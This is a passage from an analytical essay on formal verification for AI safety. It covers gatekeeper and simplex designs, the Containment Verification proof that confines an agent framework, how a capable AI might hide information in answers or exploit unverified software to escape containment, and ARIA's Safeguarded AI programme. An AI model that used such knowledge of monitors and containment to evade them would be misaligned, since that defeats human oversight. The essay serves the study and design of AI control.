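Dickson makes a similar argument from a real case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. It guaranteed that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

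About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. If those figures are right, verification that removed all of the software risk would lower the failure rate from about 50% to 40%. These are rough historical figures, and the rate for a modern mission may be quite different.

The example is good evidence that verifying software does not verify the whole mission. It is weaker evidence that nobody can prove anything useful about a physical system, because PropCheck was never meant to model the landing. Dickson supports that broader claim with self-driving cars, which use only rough models of their surroundings and have no guarantee against crashing despite heavy investment. Dickson also argues that engineers could not collect enough data to start building a precise model. For example, mapping a millionth of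 a human brain took Google researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

### Whether this is the machine in the proof

Even a perfect model of a machine would still leave open Dickson's question: "how do we know that the machine described by the proof is this machine"? The real machine might have a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor.

Ammann replies that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system. The usual method is attestation, in which a chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. An inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one in the proof certificate. A match is good evidence of which software was loaded, but it depends on the chip reporting the fingerprint correctly and the key staying secret. Ammann accepts that the hardware must also be trustworthy.

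Tamper-resistant hardware is meant to provide that trust. One proposal, quoted in a comment on Dickson's post, is for sensors to erase their private keys when they detect tampering, so that an altered device can no longer sign anything. This would protect against someone opening the case after manufacture, but not against a backdoor built in at the factory.

Verified hardware design would go further. Chip makers already use formal verification on parts of their digital circuits. But Rowhammer exploits the physics of memory cells, which a digital model leaves out. Omohundro, in a comment under Ammann's essay, accepts that ruling out physical attacks requires a model of the physical device and proofs that go beyond today's common practice. Even with those proofs, someone would have to inspect the finished chips to check that the factory followed the design. This doesn't make Dickson's question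 unanswerable, but the answer depends on supply chains and inspections as well as proof.

### Looser models

Ammann replies to the complaint that no model matches the world exactly by saying that it doesn't have to, as long as it is a sound overapproximation. Such a model can assign probabilities to some quantities and give only a range for others, so engineers do not need complete data about the starting conditions. In the geofence example, they could allow for any error up to 60 m and stop the vehicle at 940 m. The proof would then cover the sensor that was 50 m off.

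A model that allows for larger errors is more likely to be true, but fewer useful actions can be proved safe under it. If the model allows for an error of a kilometre, the only provably safe vehicle is one that never leaves its base. It is difficult to find a model that covers the errors that really occur and still permits useful work.

Ammann's example of a workable simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to win matches against people. Ammann acknowledges that the model has no certified limit on its error. A proof of safety needs such a limit, however accurate the model is in practice.

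Engineers can sometimes measure how often an assumption about sensors holds. *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, a Quanta Magazine article, describes a method that proves a vehicle safe as long as its vision system's errors stay within certain bounds, then estimates statistically how often they do. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing drones on an aircraft carrier. The method produces a probability, which may not hold in weather or lighting that the tests did not include.

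### Monitoring and a safe fallback

Ammann also proposes a runtime monitor that compares sensor readings with the model's predictions. If they disagree, the system switches to a more cautious mode.

One design, the black-box simplex architecture, includes the switch to a backup controller in the proof. An advanced controller runs the system, with a simple, conservative one as a backup. At each step, a checker determines whether the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety if the advanced one carried on. If not, the simple controller takes over. Engineers therefore need to verify the advanced controller's behaviour only a few steps ahead. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal also allows for deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down unless it passes verification again.

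All this depends on detecting the problem in time and having a safe fallback. In the geofence example, a monitor that used the same faulty sensor would miss the error, so the monitor would need an independent measurement of position. A drone can usually land, but an AI that manages an electricity grid cannot simply switch the grid off. The 2020 paper *Certified Control* argues that conventional runtime monitors are insufficient even for self-driving cars, and proposes an alternative that its authors tested in simulation and on a small racecar.

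Hatfield-Dodds rejects the approach more broadly, arguing that somebody would still have to show that the world model matches reality, and that this effort would be better spent studying the threats directly. In a comment under Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. Hatfield-Dodds considers runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but adds in the same comment that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!"

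Engineers who add a monitor accept that they have no unconditional guarantee about the world, but they can still have a conditional one. In the bound above, the proof deals with P(harm | A), while the monitor makes it less likely that a false assumption leads to harm. In the simplex design, the proof covers the switch to the simple controller, so a switch does not mean that the proof has failed. But the monitor's success rate in the field is an estimate, so the safety of the whole system is also an estimate, and "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for such a system.

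Ammann also defends the method by arguing that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that with this one the assumptions are at least written down. Outsiders can then examine them, as they can a written specification, but writing them down does not make them more likely to be true.

Whether useful overapproximations are feasible probably depends on what is being modeled. They are clearly feasible for a vehicle's position, at least without an attacker. Nobody has come close to producing one for people. One commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than N bits can manipulate a person, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N.

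## Whether the proof covers the neural network or only the software around it

A language model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Engineers could verify the program, and the main theorem would be:

∀W ∀x: Run(W, x) = f(W, x)

Here W is the set of weights, x is the input, and f is the mathematical definition of the network. The theorem would rule out errors in the code, but it holds for every possible W, so it applies equally to a model trained to deceive people and one trained to help them. A proof of what a particular model will do has to take that model's weights into account.

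Weights are much harder to reason about than kernel code. The seL4 team could state what each function was supposed to do and prove that the code did it. Training adjusts billions of weights together to improve a score, so no individual weight has a stated purpose that a proof could check.

DARPA treated learned components as a separate problem. In 2017, the last year of HACMS, it announced the Assured Autonomy programme for vehicles and other physical systems that contain machine-learning components. Its premise was that existing assurance methods assumed a system would not keep learning after deployment.

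### What network verifiers can prove

A network verifier takes a trained network and a set of inputs, and computes a range that is guaranteed to contain every output. A common property is that small changes to an image do not change the label the network gives it:

∀x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε → Label(x′) = Label(x)

The formula covers every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε. It doesn't say that the original label was right.

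The simplest way to compute the range is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. To subtract one interval from another, it assumes the worst case at each end:

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

In a comment under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Omohundro gives an example in which interval arithmetic produces too wide a range. The value of x − x is always 0, but if x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it doesn't keep track of the fact that both terms are the same number.

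The error in interval arithmetic can grow with every layer of a network. For example, suppose each layer receives two numbers, a and b, and passes on a + b and a − b. Both start between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic doubles the range at each layer, so it gives −4 to 4 after two layers. The true range is −2 to 2, because the second layer produces (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a and (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b. After 20 layers, the computed range is 1,024 times too wide. The bound is still correct, but it is useless because it includes unsafe outputs that the network never produces.

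Better verifiers track how the numbers depend on each other, so that x − x cancels. Tracking every dependence takes exponential time, so they have to approximate. They can also split each input's range into smaller pieces. If x is between 0 and 0.5, or between 0.5 and 1, the computed range for x − x shrinks to −0.5 to 0.5. But for a network with five inputs, cutting each range into ten pieces produces 100,000 cases. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the same approach would produce 10^150,528 cases.

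In 2023, the benchmarks in the field's annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, included ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and about 13,000 weights each. One property to be checked is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Another benchmark tested whether small changes to an image could change the label assigned by VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The largest Llama 3.1 language model, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, roughly 3,000 times as many as VGG-16. Leading companies rarely publish the sizes of their current models.

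Besides size, another obstacle is specifying what to prove. The collision-avoidance property is a short formula about distances and angles, but nobody has a formula for harmful text. Rounding is a third obstacle. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds warns that a proof that treats a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact will be irrelevant to the real network. Omohundro replied that a verifier can widen its intervals to include rounding errors. Another commenter answered that for a model like the 405-billion-weight Llama, the intervals would become so wide that the bounds would rule nothing out.

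Small networks that control machines are more promising. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, proposes proving them safe with neural certificates. The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If a controller halves a machine's deviation x from the target at each step, then x² is a Lyapunov function. It falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step, so the machine must settle towards the target. The verifier has to check only one step from every state instead of the machine's whole future. A second neural network can search for the certificate, and nobody needs to trust that network because the check would expose a bad certificate. But the check still has to bound what the controller does in every state, so it becomes harder as the controller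 grows.

### Agreement about large models

The two sides mostly agree about large models. Hatfield-Dodds calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about", even for a model with only a few billion of them. In a footnote to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann largely agrees and explains that the guarantees concern a formal world model, which might contain small neural networks but nothing close to the size of a large AI model. Omohundro, commenting on the same essay, accepts that direct verification is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The objection therefore does little to weaken GSAI as its advocates describe it, but it does rule out using HACMS as a precedent for proving a frontier model safe by analyzing its weights.

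Tegmark and Omohundro expected that deployed verified programs would generally not be neural networks. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, develops this idea into "vericoding", in which a neural network writes formally verified code and people deploy that code instead of the network. Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Yao's later result of 95% in Lean suggests fast progress, though the two Lean figures may not come from the same test.

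Hatfield-Dodds objects that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. People should use ordinary software where it is better, but the remaining tasks will still need neural networks, and somebody will have to deal with their risks. Tegmark and Omohundro observed in 2023 that machine-learned translators and chatbots outperform anything humans know how to code. Tegmark conjectures in response that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger fraction of their knowledge as code. The success rates are weak evidence for this because they measure how well AI writes programs from specifications, and no one has a specification for most of what a chatbot does.

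### Treating the AI as the untrusted partition

A stronger form of the analogy compares the AI to the Linux partition on the HACMS quadcopter. The red team had complete control of that partition but could not disrupt the flight. In this version of the analogy, engineers verify only the layer that limits the AI's actions.

In the gatekeeper design, the AI submits each proposed action y with a proof p that y is safe according to the world model M. The engineers verify two statements about the gatekeeper:

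Performed(y) → ∃p: Accepts(p, y)

Accepts(p, y) → Safe(y, M)

Together, the two statements imply that the system performs only actions that are safe in M. Neither refers to the AI's weights or intentions. If the AI can't find a proof, the system doesn't perform the action, even if it would have been harmless.

The black-box simplex architecture works similarly for machines that move. Here the advanced controller is a neural network, and R is the set of states from which the backup controller can still keep the machine safe. In an invented example, a robot cart is heading for a wall at 10 m/s, and its backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². The network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second. The cart would travel 11 m, reach 12 m/s and then need another 14.4 m to stop, for a total of 25.4 m. The checker allows the command if the wall is 30 m away, but if the wall is 25 m away,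 the backup controller takes over and brakes.

The proof is by induction. The cart starts in R, the checker approves only actions that keep it in R, and the backup controller can bring it to safety from anywhere in R. But the proof depends on the braking figure, and poorly modelled braking let the HACMS red team crash a ground vehicle.

The proof in *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, May 2026) covers an agent's framework, the ordinary program that reads the AI's requests and carries them out. It represents the AI as a havoc oracle, a procedure that can return any request from the fixed list the framework accepts, such as reading a file or calling a tool.

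Each effect on the outside world counts as a boundary event. The safety policy is a formula Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the state before a step, a is the AI's request, e is the boundary event and s′ is the state afterwards. The proof first shows that an abstract model of the framework satisfies the policy for every possible sequence of requests. It then shows that every step of a more detailed model corresponds to an abstract step in a way that preserves the policy. By induction, the detailed model satisfies the policy whatever the AI requests.

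Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework with four kinds of action. Language models wrote the specification and the proofs, and Dafny checked them. The verified policy has three rules:

- The agent can read files only inside a designated workspace.
- It can call only the tools on an approved list.
- It cannot exceed a fixed number of steps.

They believe this is the first such proof for an agent framework, but they acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified framework. The formal models also leave out concurrency, timing and hardware. The guarantee is strong when the framework accepts only a few narrow requests, but it covers very little if the agent can run any command. The proof doesn't cover properties such as truthfulness, because they depend on what the AI's words mean.

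The experiments also exposed a problem with specifications written by AI. A rule of the form "every path in the list of files read is inside the workspace" is automatically true if the list is always empty. For one of the two agents tested, the standard template for safety properties did not match what the agent did. A language model given the agent's code left the relevant field empty, so the rule held without restricting anything, and the specification passed all three automated quality checks. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that such lists can contain something.

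Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. The theorem does hold regardless of capability, because it already covers every possible request. But the guarantee also assumes that all effects pass through the framework, and this assumption may become less reliable. It depends partly on unverified software, such as the operating system, and more capable models are better at finding flaws in software. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend using a sandbox as well.

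### What containment leaves open

The HACMS approach relies on the architecture to enforce the desired property. Klein and colleagues allow for a few small trusted components, but expect the method to become less useful if there are too many of them or they are too large. The architecture can keep a drone's flight independent of its camera software. But someone who asks an AI for advice wants to rely on the advice itself, which comes from a very large component that nobody has verified.

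The compromised HACMS camera partition could still send false data, so the mission software had to check what it received. Checking is harder when the output is a long report. Suppose an agent may read one folder of company accounts and write one summary, which managers will act on. A verified framework could guarantee that the agent reads and writes nothing else, but it could not guarantee that the summary is true. The managers could avoid the risk by blocking or ignoring the summary, but then they would have no reason to have the agent.

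Ammann's proposal to accept only answers proved correct and unique addresses a related worry, that a clever AI could hide something dangerous in an answer that passes every check. For an answer y to a problem x, the AI would have to prove:

Correct(x, y) ∧ ∀z: (Correct(x, z) → z = y)

An AI that can give any of k correct answers or decline to answer can convey at most log₂(k + 1) bits through its choice. That is one bit when there is one correct answer and ten bits when there are 1,023. Splitting 91 into two prime factors, smaller one first, has only one answer, 7 × 13, but infinitely many programs can sort a list. Engineers could ask for the shortest such program, but proving that no shorter one exists may be far harder than proving that the program works. Ammann accepts that requiring a unique answer may be too strict and suggests limiting the information in the AI's choice instead.

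The argument is sound for problems with a precise definition of a correct answer. The approach limits what the AI can add to the answer, but whether the answer is harmless still depends on the question and the specification. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would meet the uniqueness condition, and Ammann's essay gives no estimate.

Ammann also says GSAI is meant for AI systems capable enough to be dangerous to interact with directly, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. The intended tasks are ones that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as running electricity grids and supply chains. GSAI is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular people do, unless individual differences average out over a large population. Ammann considers chatbots a poor fit because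 natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

### Scope and competitiveness

These limits make the proposal more credible, but they also support Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that advocates use closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible and the risks of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow applications could together provide broad coverage, and that securing power grids and other infrastructure would reduce the harm a dangerous AI could do. That is a reasonable case for building these applications, but it leaves general-purpose systems uncontained.

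Omohundro argues that people could give any problem they want solved to an AI that accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs. He says an AI should not act in a dangerous setting unless it can prove its plan is safe. A commenter replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Hatfield-Dodds adds that a restricted tool AI is unstable, because someone can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and carrying out the answers. A gatekeeper could still limit what such an agent does, but only where gatekeepers are required.

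Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested designing a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick, which is a small part of the wider programme. In 2024 Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that this would not succeed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has both produced a design with a formal proof that it cannot be mechanically picked and made at least three copies of the lock. If the locks exist by then, the supporter wins provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick one by the end of 2027 and all have failed. The design must be public in advance and allow at least a thousand different keys.

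The supporter later put the chance of winning below 10% but did not concede. The reason for the low estimate was that no relevant project had started in the previous six months. At these odds the supporter breaks even at a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. The first deadline is the end of December 2026. The bet tests whether formal methods can cover a simple physical object under attack, and it has no direct bearing on neural networks. If no lock is produced, that would mainly show that nobody tried to make one.

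### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), would have been the largest test of the gatekeeper idea. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced that advanced AI would help build a "gatekeeper" AI to keep other AI agents within agreed limits, for example when balancing an electricity grid. Ammann describes the original aim as building a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers.

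ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so building general tools made more sense than building specialised AI systems to use them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says it has also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids, although existing projects will run to completion. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

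The initial focus of ARIA's programme is now cybersecurity, where HACMS is a much closer precedent. ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement. Neither implies that gatekeepers are technically impossible, and the programme still plans to support systems with a main controller, a monitor and a certified backup. Ammann's 2026 plan cites HACMS as proof that verified components can withstand sustained attack "in principle", but notes that the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
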